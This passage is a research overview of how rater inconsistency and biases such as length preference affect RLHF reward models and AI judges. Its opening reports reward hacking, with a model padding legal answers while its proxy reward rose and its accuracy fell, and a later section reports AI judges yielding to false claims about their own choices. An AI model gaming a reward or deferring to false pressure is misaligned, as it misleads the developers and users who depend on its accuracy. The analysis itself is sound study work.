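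Training runs can show the same pattern. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a language model was trained on legal reasoning with a proxy reward, and its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 0.43. It went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on four. Its answers grew by an average of 86 words and used more citations and legal jargon. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.33 while the proxy reward rose. The paper's subtitle calls the reward hacking "strategic abstention", so the padding may not account for all of the lost accuracy.

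Better performance on ordinary pairs does not necessarily prevent this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes reward models that reason before scoring a response. They beat simpler models on validation tasks, but the advantage shrank and often reversed once developers optimized against them. The survey also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimization, with diminishing returns. Fresh labels help if the new responses have faults that raters can see. Raters who all give length too much weight would presumably keep approving the longer answer.

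Most controlled experiments on over-optimization provide little evidence about human cue weights. Like Aouad and colleagues, Khalaf and colleagues trained some of their reward models on labels from another reward model. No rater in such a simulation weights a cue wrongly, but over-optimization can still occur because a small network trained on limited data makes its own errors. Correcting the raters' weights would therefore remove one cause of over-optimization but leave others.

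### When noise does not average out

A reward model removes a rater's inconsistency only if the inconsistency favors no kind of response. Suppose a rater judges carefully on most days, with an achievement of 0.8, but on tired days simply prefers the longer response, and length is unrelated to quality or to the careful judgment. If tired days supply 30 percent of the rater's average judgment, that average correlates only about 0.74 with quality. A reward model learns this average, so it keeps some of the preference for length however many labels it is trained on. A developer who saw the rater judge repeated pairs inconsistently might wrongly expect more labels to solve the problem.

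*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a reward model is likely to learn the effects of raters' temporary states, because these effects push choices in one direction on certain kinds of prompt and raters who work under the same conditions may share them. The argument is theoretical and doesn't establish how often real inconsistency favors one direction.

Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) compared random and systematic rating errors in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*. Instead of human raters, they used a language model playing 14 personas, from a child to a professor, to rate 2,000 answers. Ten AI judges scored the same answers on qualities such as truthfulness and clarity, and a small model learned to predict the personas' ratings from those scores. With uncorrupted ratings, it explained about 58 percent of the variance. They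 then corrupted some personas' ratings by adding random changes of up to about three points, shifting them by a constant of up to two points, or squeezing the scale from 0–10 to 2–8. The model still explained more than half the variance with random noise in 30 percent of the personas, but less than 40 percent with systematic distortion in 50 percent of them. Squeezing the scale lowered the figure most.

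The result agrees with the argument but supports it only weakly. The two figures come from different levels of contamination, and the measure of success penalizes any error in the level or spread of the ratings, even though a constant shift or a compressed scale would disappear from pairwise labels. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that the importance of an error depends on how it relates to the behavior that optimization favors. A closer test would make some raters overvalue one cue.

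When a single reward model is trained on raters with different standards, it learns something like their average, and the divisor in the formula becomes the square root of the correlation between raters. The invented raters correlate 0.40 with each other, so the limit is 0.31 / √0.40, or 0.49, compared with 0.42 for a model of one rater. Pooling raters removes individual quirks along with the noise, which helps if the quirks are mistakes. But if they are tastes, the average may suit nobody. For example, when half the raters want brief answers and half want thorough ones, the reward for length can be near zero, although every rater cares about length.

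In a related result, Sprejer and colleagues' model explained about 58 percent of the variance when each answer's rating came from one randomly chosen persona, and about 70 percent when it predicted the average of all 14 personas. Much of the variance that had looked unpredictable was disagreement between personas.

The last requirement is enough data. If 30 percent of labels flip at random, each label on a close pair carries about (1 − 2 × 0.3)², or 16 percent, of the information it would carry without the flipping. The developer then needs about six times as many labels for the same precision, and a smaller dataset leaves the reward model with errors of its own. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) swapped a growing share of the labels in a public preference dataset and trained reward models on them. For the smaller of two architectures, pairwise accuracy stayed above 61 percent with up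 to 30 percent of labels swapped, but the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses had already halved when about 16 percent were swapped.

The correlation between the reward model's score and response length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped. Labels swapped half the time contain no information about preferences, so this correlation cannot have come from the raters. In a finite dataset, noise in the labels can produce a wrong weight in the reward model. When Wu used the model trained with half the labels swapped to pick the best of up to 64 responses, the picks were no better than random, though their scores rose steadily with the number of candidates.

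Wu also held the share of wrong labels at 30 percent and changed only which pairs were mislabeled. Swapping the labels on the clearest pairs left most of the signal intact, but swapping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. This result is surprising because the training penalty is largest for wrong labels on clear pairs. Still, the comparison shows that the number of wrong labels is a poor predictor of how much signal is lost.

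Some methods try to find and reverse wrong labels during training. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) gives each label a weight that falls as the fitted model contradicts it more strongly, and reverses the label if the weight reaches zero. The paper applies this to direct preference optimization, which trains the AI system on the labels without a separate reward model. The trained system's win rate did not fall as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 percent.

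They also prove that even someone who knew the true scores, and thought a flip as likely as not, would misjudge whether a given label was flipped with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), where the gap is the difference between the two scores. That is 27 percent at a gap of 1 and under 1 percent at a gap of 5, so wrong labels on close pairs often can't be corrected. The guarantee that their method recovers the right preferences assumes that the first fit already points in the correct direction. That assumption fails if most raters overvalue length, and the labels that look flipped may then come from the few raters who chose the shorter, correct answer.

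## Inconsistent ratings: how large they are and what reduces their effect

The fifty invented raters repeated 68 percent of their choices when asked the same questions again. Few such figures exist for real raters, because preference datasets rarely include the same person's answers to a repeated question. Researchers have had to look for accidental repeats in existing data or run small retests.

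### Accidental repeats in PRISM and PluriHarms

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, the dataset that Chen and colleagues used for policy capturing. Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models. Each participant wrote an opening message, received replies from up to four models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it, so that earlier scores wouldn't anchor later ones. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, offering two replies at every turn. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and 68,371 rated replies. Participants got no guidelines on what makes a reply good. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that a slider is more demanding than a simple choice and adds some noise to each person's ratings.

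In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people each rate the same 150 prompts once for harm, on a scale from 0 (asking about the weather in Seattle) to 100 (asking how to traffic children across borders). They rated requests, not responses. Most of the prompts are borderline by design, so people disagree about them more than they would about a typical sample.

Ghafouri and colleagues, in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched both datasets for pairs of ratings that one person had given to nearly the same thing. They measured how similar the prompts were using a language model's numerical representations of the text, and called a pair inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20 percent) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36 percent) were inconsistent.

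Neither rate measures how often people score the same item differently the second time. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs had identical responses, and in the other 71 the person may have had good reason to score the two responses differently. The PluriHarms pairs all come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. They also report that the median PRISM participant was inconsistent on 56 percent of similar pairs, but that figure seems to come from a much larger pool of about 44,000 pairs. Eight thousand opening messages with four replies each would produce about 48,000 pairs of replies to the same message, so the pool may consist mostly of different replies that deserved different scores.

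The strictest comparison covers 44 cases with the same person, prompt, response and model. The scores in these cases differed by 35 points on average. One participant rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues read each case and classified it by its likely cause:

| Likely cause | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No real preference | 25 | The greeting rated 10, 50 and 100 |
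| Preference constructed on the spot | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model, rated 87 and 54 |
| Inattention or confusion about the task | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the user's message, rated 47 and 1 |
| A real but unsettled view | 1 | A model agreeing with a political statement, rated 63 and 85 |

The 44 cases in the table were chosen because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they show what large inconsistencies look like but not how common they are. Ghafouri and colleagues don't report how many identical replies received similar scores. The classification also depends on the researchers' imagination, because they counted a case as "no real preference" when they could think of no preference that would explain it.

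Some of these repeats may have appeared at the same time. From the second turn of a PRISM conversation, both replies come from the same model, and short replies can easily be identical. In one of the 44 cases, the user thanks the model and it replies that it was happy to give tips on investing their money. The same wording is unlikely to have come up in two separate conversations. If the participant saw both copies side by side, the different scores are still odd, but they aren't evidence that the person's opinion changed between days.

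For each person and each harm theme, such as privacy, Ghafouri and colleagues also calculated the ratio of the variance of the person's ratings within the theme to the variance expected from a random selection of that person's ratings. People with low ratios, whom they call more consistent, rated prompts as more harmful than people with high ratios, by 13 points on average. But this measure doesn't use repeated items, and a rater who gives every privacy prompt a 90 counts as more consistent than one who carefully separates mild privacy questions from serious ones. The 13-point difference may therefore partly reflect how people use the scale.

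Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering out inconsistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6 percent appears to be the sum of the two. If so, filtering out the less consistent half changed the verdict on only about 11 percent of the prompts, which were chosen to be borderline.

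### Retests

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a retest of preferences between AI responses. In the main study, 87 participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on stored facts about the participant. Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response as before in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0 percent). They repeated 73.9 percent of the choices they had first marked as "much better" and 58.6 percent of those marked as "slightly better".

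The overall figure happens to match that of the invented raters, and under the same assumptions it gives a reliability of about 0.54. The figure is imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval is about 57 to 79 percent if the 75 comparisons are treated as independent, but repeated answers from the same ten people aren't fully independent. The difference between strong and slight preferences is in the expected direction, but could be due to chance in a sample this small.

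A much larger retest used choices about people instead of text. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list and number of dependent children. Participants made 60 choices per session, and six of the scenarios came up twice in every session. The order of the features and the position of the patients changed each time. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions within about two weeks and passed all the attention checks.

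Participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated scenario 6 to 20 percent of the time on average, depending on the scenario. This measure makes people look more consistent than retest agreement does, because someone who gives the less usual answer 20 percent of the time will give two matching answers only 68 percent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If everyone were equally unstable, rates of 6 to 20 percent would correspond to retest agreement of about 89 to 68 percent. So the hardest kidney scenarios produced about as much inconsistency as the pairs of AI responses.

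The easy scenarios had one feature favoring one patient and seven favoring the other, while the hard ones split the features evenly or nearly evenly. People were also less consistent when their choices depended on more features. They were modestly less consistent when they took longer to answer, which counts against haste as the main explanation for the inconsistency.

Keswani and colleagues then trained small neural networks, each on one person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. For the least stable group, predictions also tended to get worse as more time passed after training. Some participants came to rely more on the feature they cared about most, possibly because they were tired or because their views had become clearer. If their views had become clearer, averaging their early and late answers would mix provisional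 judgments with considered ones.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), an earlier and smaller study of kidney allocation, notes that psychologists expect survey developers to report retest reliability, but most preference surveys in AI do not report it. This criticism could also apply to the preference datasets used for reward models. Until more developers publish retests, 68 percent is a reasonable working figure for difficult comparisons, and the figure for obvious comparisons is probably much higher.

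### Which causes behave like random noise

Whether inconsistency averages out in a reward model depends on its cause. Inattention averages out if the rater clicks at random, but not if the rater falls back on length, like the tired rater described earlier. Someone with no opinion about two greetings also has to choose one. If the choice is arbitrary, the labels waste money but correctly teach the reward model that the greetings are about equal. But people without an opinion often choose based on some incidental feature. Wu recounts a classic experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A position effect this large would be easy to remove from preference data, because randomizing the order turns it into noise.

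People form many preferences only when asked for them. The person who rated the Kanye West answer may have seen it as balanced on one occasion and evasive on the other. If chance determines which consideration comes to mind, the ratings vary randomly around the rater's average. But if the instructions or the interface always bring the same consideration to mind, the effect is the same every time, and a retest with the same interface won't reveal it.

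Wording can change individual ratings with or without changing the average much, as two pairs of prompts in PluriHarms show. Ghafouri and colleagues judged the prompts in each pair to be equivalent requests. For two questions about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but these differences largely canceled, leaving nearly equal averages (48.2 and 49.3). For two requests to push a nuclear reactor past its safety limits, 24 percent of people gave ratings that far apart, and the averages also differed: 79.6 for the version that mentions "ignoring alarms" and 64.7 for the other. Adding raters would measure that 15-point gap more precisely but would not remove it.

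Wu found evidence that people hold these preferences weakly. Fifty participants chose between AI responses and then explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice in 91 percent of these trials, and many defended the rejected response. One praised the "specific and accurate information" in an answer that called Lucifer a planet. This suggests that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to check them. It doesn't establish that they would have chosen differently if asked again, because the swap came after they had chosen.

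### Three kinds of label noise

Machine-learning researchers usually set the causes aside and model the errors as flips, meaning labels that name the wrong response. With uniform flips, every label has the same probability ε of being wrong. If p is the probability that the rater would choose A without any flips, then

P(label favors A) = (1 − ε)·p + ε·(1 − p)

Christiano and colleagues allow for a rater who answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of those random answers are right, so ε in this formula is 5 percent.

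A single flip rate for all pairs fits the retest data poorly. If each answer has an independent chance ε of being flipped, two answers to the same question agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε). Agreement of 68 percent then implies a flip rate of 20 percent, but the implied rate is about 15 percent for strong preferences and about 29 percent for slight ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) instead uses an "instance-dependent" flip rate, which varies from pair to pair. It estimates the rate from the length of the responses, how predictable the text is to a language model, and how close the two responses' scores are.

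Noise can also vary by rater. In the simplest model, each rater has their own flip rate. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley-Terry formula from raters who are perfectly consistent. Each rater adds a fixed personal bias to each response's worth, and the choices look random only because the developer doesn't know whose bias will apply. With one label per pair, a developer can't tell whether the raters are consistent but differ from one another, or are similar but individually inconsistent. The retests show that at least some of the variation comes from individual inconsistency.

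### What noise does to accuracy

A reward model's accuracy can stay high even after training on bad labels. When Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels in a public dataset, the reward model's pairwise accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses shrank faster. Halving that gap took about 33 percent swapped labels in a larger model with 2 billion parameters, twice as many as in the smaller model. With 10 percent of labels swapped, the reward model reversed its preference on about 11 percent of pairs. Most of these reversals must have canceled out in the accuracy figure, with some right answers becoming wrong and some wrong ones becoming right.

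*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HelpSteer2 and tested it on RewardBench, a set of response pairs with known better answers. Accuracy was 84.3 percent with the original ratings and 53.2 percent when all the ratings were random, with a gradual decline in between. Accuracy on safety questions stayed above 74 percent unless all the ratings were random, while accuracy on reasoning and difficult chat questions fell more. This fits the retests, since noise should do the most damage where the correct choice is least obvious.

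In the same experiments, systematically shifting the ratings had little effect on accuracy, which was between 80.8 and 84.6 percent. Other systematic errors, such as overvaluing a cue, can still do harm because they can change which response scores higher, which a shift need not do.

The reward model's accuracy may also understate how much inconsistent ratings affect the final system. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 10 percent increase in flipped labels can reduce the trained system's win rate by 30 percent. A developer who judges the labels by held-out accuracy would probably miss a problem of that size.

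### Noise-robust losses

If the developer knows the flip rate, there is a neat way to remove the effect of uniform flips. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes it for direct preference optimization (DPO), and the same algebra works for a reward model. Let L be the usual penalty for the recorded label and L′ the penalty if the label had named the other response. The corrected penalty is

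[(1 − ε)·L − ε·L′] / (1 − 2ε)

The unwanted terms cancel when averaged over all the ways that labels can flip, which leaves the penalty for clean labels. With a flip rate of 20 percent, the corrected penalty is 1.33 times the penalty for the recorded label minus 0.33 times the penalty for the reversed label. At 40 percent the multipliers grow to 3 and 2, so the correction is still right on average but more erratic. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, and the formula divides by zero. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real flip rates between 5 and 20 percent. The retest figure of 20 percent is at the top of that range, and the figure for slight preferences is outside it.

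Xu and colleagues compare this method, rDPO, with an older one, cDPO, and their own, FA-DPO. cDPO trains the model as though each label were right with probability 1 − ε, so it stops increasing the gap between two scores once the predicted probability reaches 1 − ε. FA-DPO puts the flip formula directly into the model's predictions. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the scores apart in favor of the recorded choice when the flip rate is 20 percent.

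| Probability the model gives the recorded choice | Standard DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.70 | 1.23 | 0.21 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0.43 | 0.07 |

The top row matters most, because a label that the model finds very unlikely is the best candidate for a flip. These labels have the strongest effect in standard training. Their effect is even stronger in rDPO, which relies on the correct labels to outweigh them. FA-DPO gives them little weight, and if it estimates that a label is more likely flipped than not, it trains toward the opposite choice. This is attractive when the estimated flip rates are good but risky otherwise. Xu and colleagues first fit these estimates in a warm-up stage early in training, when a network has usually learned general patterns but not yet the noise. They then alternate between updating the estimates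 and updating the language model.

Another approach doesn't require knowing the flip rate. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses penalties whose values for the correct label (L) and the flipped label (L′) always add up to the same constant, K. If a fraction ε of labels flip, the expected penalty is (1 − 2ε)·L + ε·K. Flips shrink the penalty and add a constant, so the scores that minimize it stay the same as long as fewer than half the labels flip. The usual logarithmic penalty doesn't have this property. One of the paper's tests used images of handwritten digits, with the digit as the true reward and 10 to 40 percent of labels flipped at random.

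In most such tests, researchers add the noise themselves, so the results show that a method works when its assumptions hold. Luo and colleagues' steady win rate with up to 30 percent of labels flipped is one example. None of the methods is designed to detect a preference that most raters share. FA-DPO includes length in its estimate of the flip rate, but it uses only the responses' average length and the size of the difference between them. The estimate is the same whether the rater chose the longer or the shorter response, so FA-DPO can't detect from length alone that raters overvalue length.

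### Filtering and weighting

Developers can also drop the labels they trust least. After the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* discarded slight preferences and kept 291 strong ones. A model based on twelve features then predicted 72.8 percent of the strong preferences of people it had not been trained on. That is close to the 73.9 percent of strong preferences that people themselves repeated, so a better model may not be able to predict those labels much more accurately. However, the result doesn't show how well the model would predict preferences between close pairs, which make up a large share of the comparisons a reward model has to judge once the system being trained is good.

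Another option is to give inconsistent raters less weight. Suppose one rater mislabels 10 percent of close pairs and another mislabels 30 percent. By the (1 − 2ε)² rule, each label from the first carries 64 percent of the information in a perfect label, compared with 16 percent for the second, so the first rater's labels are four times as informative. A loss with a separate flip rate for each rater accounts for this difference automatically.

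Each rater's flip rate is hard to estimate. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend at least 15 to 20 repeated items per rater. With 20 repeats, if a rater agrees with their earlier answers 68 percent of the time, the confidence interval for that rate is roughly 48 to 88 percent, which is too wide to separate good raters from poor ones. Partly pooling the estimates across raters would help.

Weighting raters by consistency has the same drawback as screening them by it. The two raters described earlier are both right on 67 percent of pairs, but the steady one with the wrong cue weights would count more than twice as much as the erratic one with the right ones. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering or weighting by their measures improves reward models. Both probably help against careless raters and do harm when the more consistent raters have worse judgment.

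### What to buy with more labels

Suppose that matching, consistency and task predictability are all 0.8, and that all raters use the same cue weights. A single rater is then right on 67 percent of pairs. Averaging the scores of three raters raises consistency to about 0.92 and accuracy to 70 percent. Averaging the scores of an unlimited number of raters would raise accuracy to only 72 percent.

| Use of 3,000 labels | Pairs covered | Accuracy per pair | Best suited to |
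|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 3,000 | 67% | Training a reward model |
| Majority vote of three raters | 1,000 | 69% | A simple test set |
| Average score of three raters | 1,000 | 70% | A more accurate test set |

For training, labeling more pairs is usually better than collecting more labels per pair. The reward model averages noise across similar pairs anyway, and new pairs also teach it about new prompts. If a developer does collect three labels per pair, keeping all three in the training data preserves more information than replacing them with a majority vote. At a flip rate of 30 percent, three separate labels on a close pair carry 48 percent of the information in one perfect label, while their majority vote carries 32 percent.

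More raters per pair are worth the cost when the developer needs the right answer for that pair, as in a test set, or wants to know how much raters disagree. Asking different people is better than asking the same person again, because it averages out personal quirks as well as day-to-day noise. The advantage is small in the invented example, where a single label is right 60 percent of the time. Averaging two judgments by the same rater raises that to about 61.5 percent, and averaging judgments by two raters raises it to about 62 percent.

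Having the same rater label an item again is therefore a poor way to improve labels, but it is the only direct way to measure inconsistency, and it costs little. In an example from Ghafouri and colleagues, repeating 5 percent of a 10,000-label job at 50 cents per label adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Those 500 repeats would be enough to estimate the raters' average retest agreement to within about 4 percentage points. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend placing at least 20 other items between a question and its repeat. They also describe a more thorough check, which retests 20 to 30 percent of items a week or two later and adds reworded items and interviews. It roughly doubles the cost, and they suggest reserving it for datasets that many people will use.

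### AI judges

Replacing human raters with a language model almost eliminates inconsistency. In *TaP* (2025), different language models labeling the same 300 pairs of responses agreed more than 90 percent of the time, well above the rate for human annotators. A single model can be even more consistent, because developers can set it to always give its most probable answer.

Under the lens model equation, consistency alone does not guarantee accurate labels. In the 0.8 example, a perfectly consistent AI judge that uses the same cues labels pairs more accurately than a human rater only if its matching is above 0.64. Enough human labels would average out the raters' noise, so the AI judge's labels train a better reward model only if it weights the cues better than people do, with matching above 0.8; otherwise its advantage is that it costs less.

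*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared two small language models as judges of 300 answers. Each judge scored every answer three times, and nine people rated the same answers. LLaMA-3-8B gave identical scores all three times for 97.3 percent of answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3 percent. But LLaMA's scores correlated less with the average human rating (0.275, compared with 0.340 for Qwen). On average, LLaMA scored answers 23 points higher than people did, and Qwen scored them about 10 points higher.

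The experiment shows that a judge can be almost perfectly consistent while agreeing only slightly with people. Two judges are too few to establish that more consistent judges generally agree less with people, and the confidence intervals for the two correlations overlap widely. The judges were also small, and the answers came from a version of GPT-2, which is very weak by current standards.

Language models can also lose this steadiness in conversation. Wu had fifteen models choose between two responses, then calmly told them that they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always objected, but the other six accepted the false statement in 4 to 33 percent of cases. DeepSeek-R1 accepted it 1.5 percent of the time when its first answer included reasoning, but 52 percent of the time when that answer contained only a choice. Under open pressure to change their choices, the models typically did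 so about 91 percent of the time. Developers can avoid most of this problem by asking for each judgment in a new conversation.

Errors that AI judges share are harder to avoid. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, a language model judge predicted only 59.6 percent of the participants' strong preferences, and it chose answers that used personal information substantially more often than the participants did. If several AI judges have the same bias, they will agree with each other, and adding more of them won't correct it. Agreement above 90 percent may mean that the models all recognize the better response, or that they all reward the same cue.

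## Which cues raters reward: policy-capturing studies

Policy capturing can show, at least roughly, which features of the responses judges are rewarding, something that agreement among the judges doesn't show. Researchers have now applied the method to several large collections of human preferences.

### How the studies work

Researchers first list the cues, either by writing them in advance or by having a program search the responses for features that vary. They then measure each cue in every response and compare only responses to the same prompt. Suppose three answers to one question have 40, 60 and 80 words, and a rater scores them 50, 60 and 70. Subtracting the averages (60 words and 60 points) leaves differences of −20, 0 and 20 words and −10, 0 and 10 points, so each extra word goes with a score half a point higher. The subtraction removes anything that affects all three scores equally,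 such as an easy question or a generous rater.

Researchers regress ratings or choices on thousands of such differences to estimate each cue's weight, then check how well the weights predict judgments left out of the regression.

### Twelve cues in PRISM

Before their first conversation, PRISM participants rated how important it was to them that a language model be factual, helpful, safe and so on. Chen and colleagues took seven of these attributes and designed a simple text measurement for each, such as a count of cautionary phrases for safety. They added five features not covered by the survey, including length.

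The 1,396 participants rated 29,347 responses in 7,978 conversations. Their ratings of responses to the same prompt typically spanned 52 points, so there was substantial variation to explain. Each weight in the table is the change in rating associated with a one-standard-deviation difference in the cue. The regression also controlled for which of the 21 models wrote the response and where the response appeared on the screen.

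| Cue | Measurement | Survey attribute | Weight (rating points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Logarithm of the word count | None | 5.56 |
| Relevance | Similarity in meaning to the prompt | Helpfulness | 3.69 |
| Refusal language | Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | None | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | Number of list, heading and bold lines | None | 1.93 |
| Coherence | Absence of cut-off endings, repetition and similar defects | Fluency | 1.58 |
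| Personal similarity | Similarity in meaning to the participant's self-description | Values | 0.83 |
| Viewpoint markers | Phrases such as "on the other hand" | Diversity of viewpoints | 0.65 |
| Informational density | Numbers and capitalized words per 100 words | Factuality | −0.51 |
| Positive sentiment | Score from a rule-based program | None | 0.19 |
| Validation phrases | Phrases such as "great question" | None | 0.09 |
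| Lexical diversity | Variety of vocabulary | Creativity | −0.07 |
| Caution markers | Phrases such as "seek professional help" | Safety | 0.05 |

Model identity and screen position alone accounted for 19.5 percent of the variance in ratings within conversations. Adding the seven survey-based cues raised this to 22.6 percent, adding the other five instead raised it to 23.1 percent, and adding all twelve raised it to 25.6 percent. So the five cues the survey left out explained at least as much as the seven designed to match it.

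The remaining 74 percent includes unmeasured cues and differences between participants as well as inconsistency. The added percentages may also underestimate the influence of the twelve cues. If one model usually writes longer answers and people like them for their length, the regression can attribute part of that effect to the model's identity.

Later in each conversation, participants compared two responses from the same model, which rules out this confusion. The weights from the opening turn predicted the preferred response in 54.8 percent of 17,908 such pairs, slightly better than chance. Length still had the largest weight, at 1.84 points. Two responses from the same model are usually similar, which leaves less difference for any cue to explain.

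The weights also depended on the conversation. Length mattered more after long prompts. In conversations about controversial topics, the weight on length was 1.68 points higher than in unguided ones, the weight on relevance was 1.43 points lower, and the penalty for refusal language was 1.18 points smaller. A single weight for each cue therefore averages over rather different situations. PRISM's responses were short, with a median of 57 words, because the models were told to stay under 50, so we can't tell from these data whether the same people would prefer 900 words to 600.

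### What people say matters to them

Chen and colleagues found almost no link between how participants prioritized the seven attributes and what their ratings rewarded. For example, they tested whether participants who gave safety higher priority also gave cautious language more weight. When a participant's priority for an attribute was one standard deviation higher, the weight on the matching text measurement was on average only 0.09 points higher (95 percent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25). Helpfulness was a partial exception, because participants who valued it more did reward relevance more. After correction for multiple tests, this held only for absolute ratings of importance, not for priorities relative to the other attributes.

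Most of the text measurements were poor stand-ins for the attributes, so we can't conclude from them that people don't know what they want. After each conversation, participants rated how factual, safe or helpful their preferred response had been. Factuality ratings were almost unrelated to the response's density of numbers and names, and safety ratings were almost unrelated to its cautionary phrases. Length predicted factuality ratings better than the density of numbers and names did.

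Chen and colleagues therefore measured the attributes instead by averaging other participants' ratings of how factual, safe or helpful each of the 21 models' responses were. With this measure, stated priorities did predict what people rewarded, with an average link of 0.93 points, ten times as large as before. Participants who especially valued fluency, for instance, gave higher ratings to models that other people found fluent. An intermediate measure, which combined all twelve cues according to how well they predicted people's perceptions, gave a link of 0.42.

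Two checks give fairly good evidence that people's priorities mean something specific. The link disappeared when the researchers deliberately paired each priority with the wrong attribute, and a smaller link of 0.29 remained when they removed what the seven attributes had in common. These checks were needed because some models may be better overall. People who find a model helpful usually find it factual too, and the average correlation between the seven attributes across models was 0.92. The checks are weaker evidence that the type of measurement explains the whole difference, because an average over many people is also less noisy than a word count in one response. Chen and colleagues added this comparison after writing their analysis plan and describe it as exploratory.

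The survey didn't ask about length, which had the largest weight, but participants did mention it in their written feedback. Using keyword rules, the researchers found that 7 percent of participants asked at least once for shorter answers and 24 percent for longer ones. Participants who asked for shorter answers more often in their other conversations gave length less weight, by 0.78 points for each standard deviation in how often they asked. Those who asked for longer answers gave it more. The link also held when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. If the relationship is linear, a participant who asked for shorter answers every time would give length a weight of about zero. This estimate is rough because the keyword rules caught only about a fifth of the requests that an independent reader would have found. Participants' relative priorities over the seven attributes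 had no detectable link to the weight they gave length.

These results fit an older finding from the psychology of judgment, that people have real but partial insight into their own weights. The judges in the faculty-salary study described their weights badly, yet most of the accounting students recognized theirs in a display. Chen and colleagues draw on an influential 1977 explanation by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who argued that people have limited access to the causes of their judgments and instead report a plausible theory of what should have mattered, which is accurate when the theory happens to be correct. For example, a rater may correctly report that an obvious mistake made them like one response less, but not realize that bullet points made them like the other more.

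PRISM's participants also rated their reasons for each choice, and the results were much as Nisbett and Wilson would expect. A stated reason such as factuality was strongly associated with how factual the participant found the response (a standardized association of 0.55), but barely associated with the matching text measurement (0.03) or with length (0.05). The 0.55 may be inflated, because participants gave both ratings together, after choosing, and someone who likes a response may rate it highly on everything. Still, developers can't learn whether length or formatting influences raters by asking for their reasons. They can't safely rely on written guidelines either. *Whose Alignment?* cites a 2003 study in which practitioners' decisions departed from their organizations' guidelines.

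### Letting a program find the cues

A list of cues written in advance can only test what the researchers already suspected. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) instead used a program to look for cues in seven preference datasets. The program represents the meaning of each response as a list of numbers and subtracts one response's numbers from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features, using only about four for each pair. This limit makes each feature more likely to represent a single recognizable contrast.

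Next, a language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and writes a short description of it, such as "uses emojis". To check the description, another language model applies it to 300 new pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the model's answers correlate with the feature's values. Finally, the researchers run the usual regression of raters' choices on the features, holding length constant. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as math problems, so their results mostly concern advice, opinion and conversation.

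On average, the features achieved 67 percent of a full reward model's improvement over chance. Some of the rest may be hard to put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared models that used only written criteria and computer-checkable measurements with models trained directly on texts and verdicts such as prizes, acceptances and votes. The criteria and measurements captured at least 85 percent of the predictable preference in law and journalism, but only 61 to 85 percent in fields such as creative writing and peer review. A list of named cues is likely to miss more of a rater's stable judgment of a short story than of a legal comment.

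A regression also can't estimate a weight for a cue that never varies. Participants in PRISM and in another dataset, Community Alignment, received the same instruction to talk with a model about their values. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed mainly in tone, style and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's responses came from one model instructed to give four diverse answers, and they differed in content, such as whether they suggested practical steps or a change of mindset. Movva and colleagues point out that developers can analyze how responses vary before paying for any labels.

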